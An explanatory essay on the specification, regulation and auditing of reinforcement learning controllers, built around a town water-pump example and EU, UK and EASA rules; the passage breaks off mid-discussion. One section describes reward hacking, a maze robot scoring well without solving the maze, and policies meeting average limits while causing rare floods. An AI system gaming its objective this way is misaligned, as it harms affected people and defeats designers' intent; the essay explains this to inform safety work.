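# Who Specifies and Audits the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Systems

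## What is a learned controller, and who are the parties to its deployment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Engineers have applied it to board games, robots, advertising auctions, warehouse stock and the cooling of buildings. It produces a learned controller, a system that chooses actions by a rule found in training, whereas a conventional controller follows rules that an engineer wrote. People still decide what earns the score, what the controller can measure and where it trains. Those decisions determine much of the controller's safety, but an outsider can't check them by reading a set of written rules.

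### A controller for a water pump

A controller might run a pump that lifts water from a reservoir into a tank above a small town. Every five minutes it receives observations of the tank level, the hour, the town's demand and the price of electricity. It then takes one of two actions, pump on or pump off. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. A conventional policy for this pump is a short written rule, such as turning it on when the tank is below 40 percent full and off when it is above 90. A learned policy is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that nobody sets by hand.

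Instead, someone writes a reward function, a formula that scores every step. For the pump, it might add a point whenever the town gets all the water it needs and subtract the cost of electricity. Training runs the policy, records what happened, and adjusts the policy's numbers to make actions that preceded high totals more likely. It repeats this many times.

The total usually counts near rewards for more than distant ones, a practice called discounting. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as the controller planning over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the pump's horizon is 100 steps, or a little over eight hours, which is long enough to fill the tank at night for the morning peak. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is only fifty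 minutes, and training gives almost no credit for water stored overnight.

Training a controller on a real town's water system would cause dry taps and flooded streets, so engineers mostly train it in a simulator. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning, includes one much like this example. In it, a learned controller runs the pumps of a simulated residential water network and must meet as much demand as possible while keeping the risk of overflow low.

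Release means connecting the policy to the real pump, and a good simulated score does not settle whether someone should do that. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that a learned controller ran a simulated energy plant for 90 days at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the plant's rule-based controller. Over three days on the real plant, the learned controller cost 8.6 cents and the rule-based one 8.3. The temperature deviation used to measure security of supply was 3.5 kelvin under the learned controller and 1.1 under the rule-based one. The real trial was short, but the cost ranking reversed even though the simulator had been calibrated.

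One response is to make release a formal decision. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a statistical gate with three outcomes: deploy, do not deploy, or abstain, in which case a conventional controller stays in use. On two industrial process-control tasks, the method had a "false-go" rate of 4.4 percent. Its guarantees hold only relative to a deployment contract, which somebody has to write and validate.

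### The limit somebody has to choose

The pump's reward function leaves out overflow. An engineer could subtract a penalty for each spill, but the size of that penalty would determine how much spilled water is worth trading for cheaper electricity. Real reward functions contain many such trade-offs. The one in *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up eight weighted terms, including three for tracking the requested power, one for abrupt commands and a bonus for efficiency. The designers increased two of the tracking weights for a comparison controller so that it would prioritize tracking.

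The alternative is a constraint, a limit on a measured cost that stays separate from the reward. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le \epsilon$$

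Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $c_t$ the cost at that step, which for the pump could be 1 if the tank overflows and 0 if it does not. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over all the ways that demand and weather might turn out under that policy. In words: among the policies whose expected total cost is no greater than the limit $\epsilon$, find the one with the highest expected total reward. (Constraints take other forms too, such as a limit that must hold at every single step.)

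Someone has to choose $c_t$ and $\epsilon$, because no algorithm supplies them. That means deciding whether a litre over the rim counts the same as a flooded cellar, and how much of either is tolerable. The choice is easy to get wrong even in the toy case. If we ignore discounting and set the limit at an average of half an overflow step per day, a five-minute spill every other day meets it, and so does a one-hour flood every 24 days. The difference probably matters to the people in the street below the tank, though it may not matter to the utility's engineer.

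A limit in this form is therefore only part of a safety requirement, which is a checkable statement of what the deployed system must or must not do, including any permitted failure rate. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's definition of safe reinforcement learning requires constraints, a reward that matches the real objective of the task, and a way for humans to intervene.

### Frozen, retrained, or still learning

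What a tester can certify depends on whether the policy changes after release. The simplest arrangement is a fixed policy. Gazi and colleagues cite the controller that beat champion human players of the racing simulator Gran Turismo, which its designers trained entirely in simulation and then ran without further learning. A fixed policy still reacts to its observations, as the pump still goes on and off with the tank level, but the mapping from observations to actions does not change, so the policy that the tester examined is the one that runs. However, the policy also does not adapt as towns grow and pipes age. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar trade-off for policies learned from a fixed dataset, which are easier to document but more exposed to drift in the world around them.

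Other developers retrain on a schedule. Alibaba uses a system called DeepStock to decide how much stock to order for its Tmall shopping platform. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that the company retrains it roughly every six weeks on the latest ninety days of data. Each retraining produces a new policy, so a test result applies for only about six weeks unless someone repeats the test or shows that the retraining process reliably produces acceptable policies.

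A third group of systems learns during use. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages physical activity, uses an algorithm that decides whether to send a walking suggestion, observes the response, and adjusts. Nobody can inspect the final policy before deployment because it doesn't exist yet. Designers can fix the learning procedure, and Gazi and colleagues note that clinical trials often require the team to specify the algorithm and its settings in advance, since a change midway could invalidate the results. Designers revise the system between deployments. HeartSteps has been deployed four times, first with sedentary adults in the American Midwest and most recently with adults with obesity in the Southwest.

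### Why the usual software roles fit badly

In a conventional software project, the customer states what the program should do, a programmer writes rules to match, a tester checks the rules against the customer's statement, and an operator runs the program. Several parts of this arrangement fit reinforcement learning poorly.

A learned controller's safety depends on how somebody specified its task. Gilbert and colleagues contrast this with most machine learning, where the main risks lie in a model's outputs, which people can judge after the fact. In their example, a self-driving car with too short a planning horizon may slam on the brakes just before each stop sign, while one with too long a horizon may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel. Both cars do what their specification rewards. The choice of observations matters as much. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning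 systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) points out that a car with sensors pointed only at the road surface shifts the burden of safety onto pedestrians.

The best-known failure of specification is reward hacking, where a policy scores well through behaviour its designers did not want. Suppose a designer wants a robot to find its way through a maze, and sets the reward at each step to minus the squared distance between the robot and the exit. The robot may learn to go around the outside of the maze, reaching the exit with an excellent score but without solving the maze. The designer made the mistake when turning an intention into a formula, so a tester would find no bug in the code.

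The second difficulty is that a sequence of actions can cause harm even when each action looks acceptable. Suppose the town requires the pump to run whenever the tank is below 30 percent. Overnight the controller leaves the pump off for 48 decisions in a row, and the level falls from 80 percent to 32. When demand peaks in the morning, the controller switches the pump on at once, but the level still drops two points every five minutes, and the tank is empty 80 minutes later. An inspector who checks the log line by line finds no breach. Developers often penalize bad states and actions, but as Lambert and colleagues observe, it is hard to anticipate where in the sequence the crucial action will occur.

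Urban drainage depends on this kind of timing. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) describes a design for the Chaohu drainage system in which a language model reviews a learned policy's pump commands before rain arrives. The language model may switch on extra pumps, at three levels of intensity, but its instructions forbid it to switch any pump off. Anyone can check whether the model obeys this rule by looking at each action separately. Judging whether draining started too late, or so early that it wasted energy and unsettled the pressure in the pipes, requires looking at the hours before and after the action.

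Third, the controller changes the environment that supplies its later data. A recommender learns from what people watched, and people can only watch what some recommender showed them. YouTube's engineers ran into this problem when they trained part of their system on logs from earlier recommenders. Rawat explains that a learner without a correction tends to keep recommending whatever viewers had already seen most. When the engineers added a correction, nominations of videos outside the historically top ranks rose nearly threefold. The controller can also change the behaviour of people who don't use it. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, a news recommender optimised for clicks leads editors to write clickbait, which the recommender then has to choose from. Because the policy, stored data and environment all change together, finding the cause of a failure is much harder than rerunning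 a program on the input that broke it.

None of this is entirely unique to reinforcement learning, as Gilbert and colleagues concede. Any prediction model that a company keeps retraining on new data can fall into the same loops, and a thermostat also acts in sequences. But an expert chose the thermostat's settings and can explain them. With a learned controller, most of the responsibility that used to sit with the programmer shifts to whoever wrote the specification, and if the controller keeps learning, some of it shifts to whoever runs the system.

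### The parties and what each one knows

Five parties have a stake in the pump. Practitioners, meaning the engineers and managers who do the work, may belong to either of the first two.

| Party | Part in the pump's deployment | What it knows that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the controller and supplies it | The reward function, the constraints, the versions it tried and rejected |
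| Deployer | The water utility that runs it | The state of the real pipes, when staff overrode the controller, what happened on bad days |
| Regulator | The public authority that sets or enforces requirements | Incidents and complaints across many utilities |
| Auditor | A body independent of the developer that checks its claims | The results of its own tests, and how rival products compare |
| People affected | Households, and neighbours below the tank | Low pressure, damp cellars and other harms that no sensor records |

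The gaps matter because each party needs something from another row. Gilbert and colleagues argue that outside regulators need complete documentation of the policy, the specification behind it, and the alternatives the designer considered and dropped. Only the developer has that last item. They propose recording it in a standing document, the Reward Report. They also expect civil society groups to notice effects on particular populations sooner than agencies do, partly because a harm may appear outside the field an agency watches.

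Often one company fills the first two rows. Meta trains and runs the agents that bid in its advertising auctions, though they spend advertisers' money. In Rawat's account, even a slightly poor bidding policy could lose millions of dollars within hours, so the company does not put undertrained policies on live traffic. In building cooling, by contrast, researchers worked with the building-management firm Trane Technologies on live trials of a controller called BCOOLER, which they compared with Trane's own controllers. The system also had to make sense to facility managers, so the researchers replaced discounting with a fixed planning horizon, which the managers found easier to reason about.

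When the developer and deployer are separate, each can plausibly blame the other. *DEPLOY-RL* offers a release gate but leaves "operational validation" to its users. Responsibility is even harder to divide when the system keeps learning. Gilbert and colleagues consider a viewer who starts watching violent extremist videos and whose recommender then learns to offer nothing else. The developer built the learning rule, the platform ran it, and the viewer supplied the data.

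### Where learned controllers are in use

Documented cases are fewer than the publicity suggests. Rawat surveyed field applications outside games, robotics and the training of language models, and found that they "are rare, and few have adequate documentation". Sources from 2025 and 2026 support the following, most of them trials:

- Stock ordering at Alibaba, in routine use. As of October 2025 DeepStock managed replenishment for all Tmall products, more than 100,000 of them across about twenty main warehouses. The evidence is a preprint that withholds some details as confidential, and Rawat cautions against reading it as independently audited.
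- Health prompts in HeartSteps, in repeated study deployments, with a fifth in preparation according to Gazi and colleagues.
- Plasma control on an experimental fusion device. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports runs on the machine itself, after simulated tests in which one fixed policy handled four different plasma scenarios without retuning.
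- Scheduling in a factory that makes elevator door parts. The pilot in *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) covered a single order of five workpieces.
- The industrial energy plant described above, for three days.

Rawat also documents older deployments at YouTube, Facebook and Meta, but the accounts of them date from 2019 to 2023, so those systems may no longer be running. The survey's tally omits Google's data-centre cooling, a frequent example in talks about the field, because Rawat found no public primary source confirming that reinforcement learning controls it.

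## Who decides how safe a learned controller must be?

Before anyone trains the pump controller, somebody has to decide how often it is acceptable for the tank to flood the people below it. Somebody also has to work out how the controller could cause a flood, for example by filling the tank on a night when the town uses little water. And somebody has to set the highest permitted water level for this particular tank, given its sticking valve and its neighbours. The acceptable risk, the hazards of the system and the limits at a site call for different knowledge, and the same party need not decide all of them, though people often treat them as one decision about "safety".

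### How much risk the public must accept

Public authorities have the best claim to set the acceptable risk. The households below the tank did not choose the controller, get little of the money it saves and cannot opt out. If the utility decides how often they may be flooded, it gains from a lax limit while the households bear the damage. An authority can also hold competing developers to the same limit, so that cautious developers do not lose orders to careless ones.

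Developers have a serious claim too, because they know what is technically achievable. A limit stricter than anyone can meet may keep a worse system in use. If the staff who now run the pump flood the street twice a year, banning a controller that would flood it once a year causes one extra flood a year. A deployer may know better than a ministry what its customers would give up for cheaper water, especially if the deployer is a municipal utility whose board answers to the same voters.

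These are good reasons to consult developers and deployers before setting a number, but weaker reasons to let the party that profits set it alone.

Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle proposes a level of risk, and the approval authority judges it. The manufacturer must define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven manual vehicles and the state of the technology, where such information exists. A footnote gives an indicative figure, but the manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

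### Numbers and words

That indicative figure is $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. Aviation's best-known limit looks much stricter. The European certification specifications for large aeroplanes require that a catastrophic failure, one that would typically destroy the aircraft and kill many people, be "extremely improbable". In the accompanying guidance, this means an average probability of about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, or one in a billion. The specifications also require that no single fault can cause such a failure.

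The guidance explains where the billion comes from. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The drafters therefore aimed for no more than one system-caused catastrophe per ten million hours in new designs. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the total equally among them:

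$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The aviation limit is 100 times stricter than the automated driving figure, but it applies to each failure condition separately, while the driving figure covers the whole vehicle. Multiplying the aviation limit by the assumed 100 conditions makes the two figures equal. The events also differ, since one catastrophic failure can kill everyone on an airliner. The comparison below assumes 150 people on the aircraft, all of whom die, and 1.5 people in the road vehicle.

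| What is compared | Airliner | Automated road vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official figures | $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for each failure condition | $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour | Aviation 100 times stricter |
| The whole vehicle | $10^{-7}$ catastrophic failures per hour | $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour | Same number, different events |
| Expected deaths per vehicle hour | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-7}$ | Aviation 150 times looser |
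| Expected deaths per person-hour on board | $10^{-7}$ | About $0.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | Aviation about 1.5 times looser |

Even the last row is rough. The road figure includes pedestrians and covers crashes from every cause, while the aviation limit leaves out pilot error and weather, so I would not use either number to argue that one industry is safer than the other. A numerical standard is incomplete until someone states the event, the unit of exposure and the share of the system it covers. At these rates, confirming compliance from operating experience alone would take tens of millions of hours or more.

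Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its safety standard in words rather than numbers. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for road safety in Great Britain to be better with the vehicles than without them. British courts have long used a similar phrase to judge human driving, so there is experience in applying it to particular manoeuvres. A judge or an examiner can form a view on whether a car should have slowed down beside a parked ice-cream van, which can't be determined from a fatality rate.

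To train a controller, though, somebody must turn the phrase into something measurable, and the choice of comparison driver matters a lot. Britain had about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2023, according to Department for Transport statistics. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, that is $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, somewhat above the EU's indicative figure. But the average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. If excluding careless drivers removes a fifth of the deaths and hardly any of the traffic, the benchmark falls to $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. If it removes half the deaths, the benchmark falls to $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$. The EU's figure lies between the two, so the verbal standard could be looser or stricter than the numerical one, depending on who counts as careful.

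These standards apply equally to hand-written and learned controllers. They do not specify how a developer should reflect them in a reward function.

### Is choosing a reward a public decision?

Suppose that filling the pump's tank overnight saves €8 but carries a one-in-ten chance of a spill. If the reward function subtracts €50 for each spill, the expected penalty is €5, which is less than the saving, so the controller learns to fill the tank. If it subtracts €100, the expected penalty rises to €10, and the controller learns to hold back. The engineer who sets the penalty is therefore putting a price on damage to the neighbours' cellars, perhaps without having met the neighbours.

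Gilbert and colleagues claim that specifying rewards "often amounts to a decision of public policy", partly because they think the main risks lie in the specification. In shared settings, the specification includes contested judgements, such as what counts as good traffic flow on a public road. The designers who make those judgements have no public mandate, yet their choices may change how the road works for everyone. Public bodies should therefore take part before training as well as assess behaviour afterwards.

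They want algorithm designers to become more like civil engineers, whose credentials public authorities certify and whom society trusts with critical infrastructure. Agencies such as the US Department of Transportation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would guide the important design criteria, but the proposal does not call for officials to write reward functions.

A sceptic can reply that regulators lack the expertise for this and should set outcomes only. The premise has some support. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists among the open questions what expertise an authority needs, and which evidence it can review directly or should send for independent assessment. If aviation authorities still have to ask this after long experience of certifying complex machines, a municipal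 water inspectorate is unlikely to be better prepared.

Reading the reward formula might not help much. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, note that the best actions a learner finds are often unpredictable, because it finds them by interacting with its environment. The same reward can produce different behaviour in a different simulator or with a different planning horizon. Behaviour can also stay the same when the reward looks very different. For example, multiplying every term by ten doesn't change which policy is best. An official who approved the pump's €100 penalty would not know how often the tank would overflow. A rule allowing one spill a year addresses what the neighbours care about and leaves the developer free to find a cheap way of meeting it.

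I think this reply succeeds against any scheme in which officials approve reward formulas line by line, but someone still has to make the public decision about which outcomes are acceptable. The EU's indicative rate would allow a fleet that drives 100 million hours a year to cause ten deaths in that time. That limit doesn't distinguish between passengers and cyclists, so a reward that weighs a passenger's comfort heavily against a cyclist's clearance could shift deaths from one group to the other while still meeting it. A regulator can prevent that by setting a separate limit for people outside the vehicle, which lets her make the trade-off herself, in public, without reading the reward function.

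Outcome rules work less well where nobody counts the harm. Gilbert and colleagues discuss YouTube, which pursued and reached a goal of a billion hours of watch time a day while critics accused its recommendations of radicalising viewers. A regulator who wanted to set an outcome would have to measure radicalisation and separate the recommender's contribution from everything else in viewers' lives. Gilbert and colleagues themselves ask whether political instability comes from the mere presence of conspiracy videos or from a company's decision to optimise an undesirable metric. When that question has no agreed answer, the metric is one of the few things an outsider can examine and argue about. (Most of the recommenders they discuss relied largely on conventional machine learning at the time.)

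The case for involving the public in setting the reward itself is strongest for media systems and weakest for equipment whose failures are visible and countable. Most of the pump's failures are of this kind, though low water pressure in a few top-floor flats could go unrecorded for years.

### Who is left out

Involving a public authority doesn't guarantee that everyone affected is heard. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem using the example of a fishery where a learned controller sets the annual catch quota. The controller observes only the size of the fish stock, and its reward equals the harvest. It is trained in a simulated fishery, and a manager then uses the trained policy to get a quota for the real stock.

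In their account, people can hold three kinds of power over this design. Whoever defines the reward can favour one interest over another. Whoever limits the forms a reward or an environment can take sets the agenda. The least visible power belongs to whoever chooses the states and actions, because those choices determine what the system can represent. If a controller's only input is the state of the fish stock, it cannot respond to the decline of a seabird that feeds on those fish, and if it can only set quotas, it cannot close a spawning ground for a month, even if that would work better.

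The harvest reward also doesn't depend on who catches the fish. Suppose one plan allows 100 tonnes in each of two years, and another allows nothing in the first year and 200 tonnes in the second. Without discounting, both plans earn the same reward. A company with a dozen trawlers can get through the closed year, but a family with one boat may have to sell it. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because neither the state nor the reward includes how the catch is distributed.

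Chapman and colleagues' second example is a simplified model of the planet in which a controller chooses among a carbon tax, nature protection and renewable energy subsidies. They worry that private firms could influence which policies are included to suit their own finances. Even if an elected government made the final decision, a supplier's software might already have narrowed the options.

One good objection, which Chapman and colleagues largely concede, is that powerful actors framed environmental problems to their own advantage long before reinforcement learning. Ordinary fishery models also leave out seabirds and small boats. But Chapman and colleagues argue that the technology shifts some of this power to developers, a new party, and that a learned policy is harder to question than an analytical model. They were writing mainly about proposals, since few environmental agencies used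 the method. I find their argument persuasive about what to check before adoption, but it is not evidence that learned quotas have harmed anyone.

Aviation offers a modest example of consulting the public. According to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, EASA planned a large public survey for 2026 with five scenarios, including automatic drone landings and aircraft that taxi by themselves. It would ask how much control humans should keep and when an AI system may decide, and would compare the answers with an earlier survey of aviation professionals. EASA intends to use the results when it updates its guidance, but not to determine whether it authorises particular systems. That seems right for a technical approval, but it means the survey can't replace a decision about how risk should fall on different people. The World Economic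 Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), an opinion piece by Eding Yi, raises this point about air taxis, which will need rules on who benefits and who bears the risk. Some of that risk falls on people under the flight path who are not passengers.

### Who looks for the hazards

Authorities rarely have the knowledge needed to find out how a system can fail. The developer has the strongest claim to this task, because it knows what the simulator leaves out and can change the training when it finds a problem.

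*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts an established method of hazard analysis to policies trained by reinforcement learning. The method looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some context. Analysts divide the task into subtasks, identify unsafe actions in each one and describe the scenarios that could lead to a loss. The developer then changes the training to counter those scenarios, and the analysts repeat the process with the new policy. The paper demonstrates the procedure on a drone that learns to navigate and land.

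The hazard analysis cycle ends when the analysts have reduced the loss scenarios to a level that meets the mission's objectives. The analysis isn't sufficient by itself, because a developer that also chooses the acceptable level can end the analysis whenever the budget runs out.

Deployers can find hazards that developers might miss. A technician at the water utility may know that the valve sticks in frost, or that a neighbour's garage lies below the street. An authority can require a developer to consider a hazard that first appeared in a competitor's product. It is sensible for the developer to carry out the analysis, with a duty to include the hazards that deployers and authorities report. But a developer under commercial pressure may overlook hazards that are expensive to fix, so there is also a case for an independent check.

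The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, lets manufacturers assess the conformity of most machinery themselves. It requires an independent body to assess a short list of products, even where the manufacturer has followed European standards. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

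This rule requires independent assessment only if the learned component performs a safety function. Suppose the pump's learned controller only saves electricity, and a simple float switch cuts the power when the water nears the rim. The float switch then performs the safety function, so the rule doesn't require independent assessment of the learned controller. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions, which is probably good engineering anyway.

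The other is the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define. A controller that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits the term. A policy that a developer trained in a simulator and then froze is a harder case, because its behaviour evolved only before sale. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider possible hazards from a machine's intended evolution after it reaches the market, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of systems that keep changing. Under that narrower reading, many fixed policies would not need the independent check, although they can be as hard to understand as policies that keep learning.

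### The gap in aviation

Aviation has precise limits on acceptable risk and a strong tradition of hazard analysis, but it doesn't yet have binding rules for applying them to reinforcement learning.

Part of the difficulty is that aviation engineers assign each piece of software an assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause, rather than calculating a failure rate as they do for a hydraulic pump. The level determines how thoroughly the software must be developed and checked. For conventional software, much of that checking consists of tracing each line of code back to a requirement, but a neural network has no lines that correspond to requirements.

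EASA's guidance of early 2023 addressed supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Ribeiro and colleagues found no legal framework for deploying reinforcement learning in air transport, so they proposed one. Their framework has four levels, from D for minor consequences to A for catastrophic ones, and a system's level also depends on how much authority it has over the human user. Each level adds requirements to those below it, and an applicant in doubt must assume the stricter level. They would also require a new certification whenever a developer retrains a policy in a safety-critical role.

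EASA has since moved along two tracks, one of which is formal rulemaking. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aerospace Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning (the latter finds patterns in data without known answers) and leaves reinforcement learning for a future extension. The proposal is also limited to systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A controller trained by reinforcement learning and given full authority over an aircraft would therefore be excluded on both grounds. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

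The other track is exploratory. On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI. EASA (2026) said this issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August. The 239-page document isn't law. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay explaining the document's opening chapters, quotes its statement that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

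Several of its general objectives bear directly on a learned controller, according to that essay:

- The applicant characterises the system and assesses its safety, security and ethics before anything else, whatever the application.
- It describes precisely the operating domain, which then partly replaces the tracing of behaviour to written requirements.
- It shows that the training data, scenarios or knowledge base are correct, complete and representative, and that the system copes with situations it never met in training.
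- For highly automated systems, either a remote person steps in when alerted, or a separate oversight system does the job of a watchful human.

The mention of scenarios matters for reinforcement learning because a learned controller generates its own data by acting in a simulator, whereas a supervised model learns from a dataset that an inspector can sample. The inspector therefore has to ask whether the simulator matches real flight conditions and which situations the developer made it produce. Ribeiro and colleagues had already made the match between simulated and real environments one of the main elements of their scheme.

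The concept paper also proposes giving credit for a system's "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for accidents that it prevents. Under the proposal, an applicant who shows that a system makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one step. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. This turns the developers' argument about worse systems staying in use into a procedure run by a public body. It is in some tension with EASA's statement to the Asia-Pacific authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The two are compatible if "safety" refers to the whole operation, but much would then depend on how the board counts accidents that did not happen.

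Progress has been slow to reach the rules since the comment period closed. EASA put reinforcement learning on the programme of a conference in Cologne on 8–10 September. On the last day, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving towards requirements for specific domains. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, names the earlier Issue 02 of the concept paper as its basis. The new concept paper's guidance on reinforcement learning will therefore have to enter the formal process before it can become binding.

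In the meantime, some engineers try to meet the existing objectives by avoiding the hardest question. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses simplified versions of a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots or drones how to avoid another aircraft. The advice comes from a very large table, which engineers computed by mathematical optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. A neural network learns to reproduce the table, and a smaller table stores the correct advice for every entry the network gets wrong. The networks alone reproduced 99.65 percent of the entries for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77 percent for vertical ones. With the corrections, the combined systems match the original table at every point in it, and they take up about 5 and 223 mebibytes, where the full table would need 4,096.

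The paper concludes that this construction meets EASA's objectives for requirements-based verification (LM-10 and IMP-11) and for generalisation (LM-04), however good or bad the network is. That seems a fair claim for these reduced systems, one of which assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. But the construction depends on having a table of right answers, and developers usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't have one. Even perfect agreement with the table can't show that the people who made the table chose the right balance between needless evasive manoeuvres and near misses, which is again a question of acceptable risk.

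### Limits set on site

The safety decision that deployers can most reasonably claim is what limits to set for a particular installation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the BCOOLER trials, conducted with Trane Technologies at two facilities. The people responsible for the sites set the limits within which the controller had to work, such as acceptable ranges for water temperatures and equipment settings.

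The controller handled those limits separately from its goal of saving energy. It generated many candidate settings and discarded any that themselves broke an equipment limit. Learned models then predicted the energy use and temperatures for each remaining candidate, and the controller discarded those predicted to push a temperature out of range. It chose among the rest mainly by predicted energy use. The controller used about 9 percent less energy than Trane's existing control at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

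Because the limits act as a filter when the controller makes a decision, a manager can in principle tighten one without asking the developer to rewrite the reward. This matters because site limits change, for example when a chiller comes back from repair or a hotel fills up for a conference. Luo and colleagues list complex and changing constraints among the main difficulties of the work.

Later research has produced similar results in a more demanding setting. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on records of past operation and used it to run air-cooling units in a working data centre. They report savings of 14 to 21 percent in cooling energy over 2,000 hours of experiments, with no breach of safety or operating limits. Each system's developers reported their own results, and neither study shows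 how the controller would behave if a careless manager set its limits too loosely.

Cooling is also an unusually good case for letting the deployer set the limits. When a building gets too warm, the tenants complain to the manager who chose the temperature range, and the same manager pays if the equipment wears out. The pump is different, because the utility saves on electricity while the neighbours bear the risk of flooding. Badly maintained cooling towers, however, can spread Legionella bacteria to people in the street, who have no contract with anyone in the building. A public health authority therefore has good reason to set rules for the towers that no manager can relax.

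Developers have a claim at the site as well, because they know the conditions in which they trained and tested the policy. A manager who widens a limit may send the controller into situations where its predictions are worthless. For the pump, the three claims fit together if the strictest one prevails:

$$h_{\max} = \min(h_{\text{authority}},\ h_{\text{developer}},\ h_{\text{site}})$$

Here $h$ is the highest permitted level in the tank. Suppose the authority forbids levels above 95 percent, and the developer has tested the controller only up to 92. The utility chooses 88 because the valve needs repair. It can lower that limit at any time, and can raise it to 92 if it repairs the valve. To go above 92 it needs new tests from the developer, and to go above 95 it needs the authority to change the rule. The utility still has a reason to raise the limit to 92 without repairing the valve, because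 a fuller tank lets it buy more of its electricity at night.

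## How does a safety requirement become something a controller can learn?

Suppose the authority, the developer and the utility have agreed that the water in the pump's tank must not rise above 88 percent. Since a neural network has no written rule to edit, the developer can train the policy to respect the limit, enforce the limit with a device outside the policy, or do both. Each method changes what the requirement means, sometimes enough to allow the accident the authority wanted to prevent.

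### Penalties and limits

The simplest method is a penalty in the reward function, such as €10 for every cubic metre spilled. The engineer sets the penalty, then tests how much the trained controller spills. In the constrained form described earlier, the engineer instead sets a limit on the average spill, and the training algorithm searches for the penalty. Lagrangian algorithms raise the penalty while the controller spills more than the limit and lower it when the controller spills less. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways of stating a constraint. A limit on the average is among the most popular, partly because it has the same mathematical structure as the reward.

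The earlier limit on overflow steps did not distinguish frequent short spills from a rare long one, and policies that meet the same limit can differ far more than that. Suppose the limit is an average of 1 cubic metre spilled per night. Policy A spills exactly that much every night over eight hours, and the gutter carries it away. Policy B spills nothing on 999 nights out of 1,000, but on the remaining night the tank overflows for five hours and puts 900 cubic metres into the street. Policy B averages 0.9 cubic metres per night, so it meets the limit by a wider margin than policy A.

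A penalty has the same weakness. At €10 per cubic metre, policy A's penalty averages €10 a night and policy B's averages €9, so if both use the same electricity, training favours policy B, the one that floods. A tester who simulates 100 nights of policy B has a 90 percent chance of never seeing a flood.

A third form limits the probability of a bad run. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez write it as:

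$$P\Big(\sum_t c_t > \eta\Big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the total cost that a single run should not exceed, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. A fourth form is stricter and requires the cost to stay under a limit at every step. The two policies fare differently under these forms:

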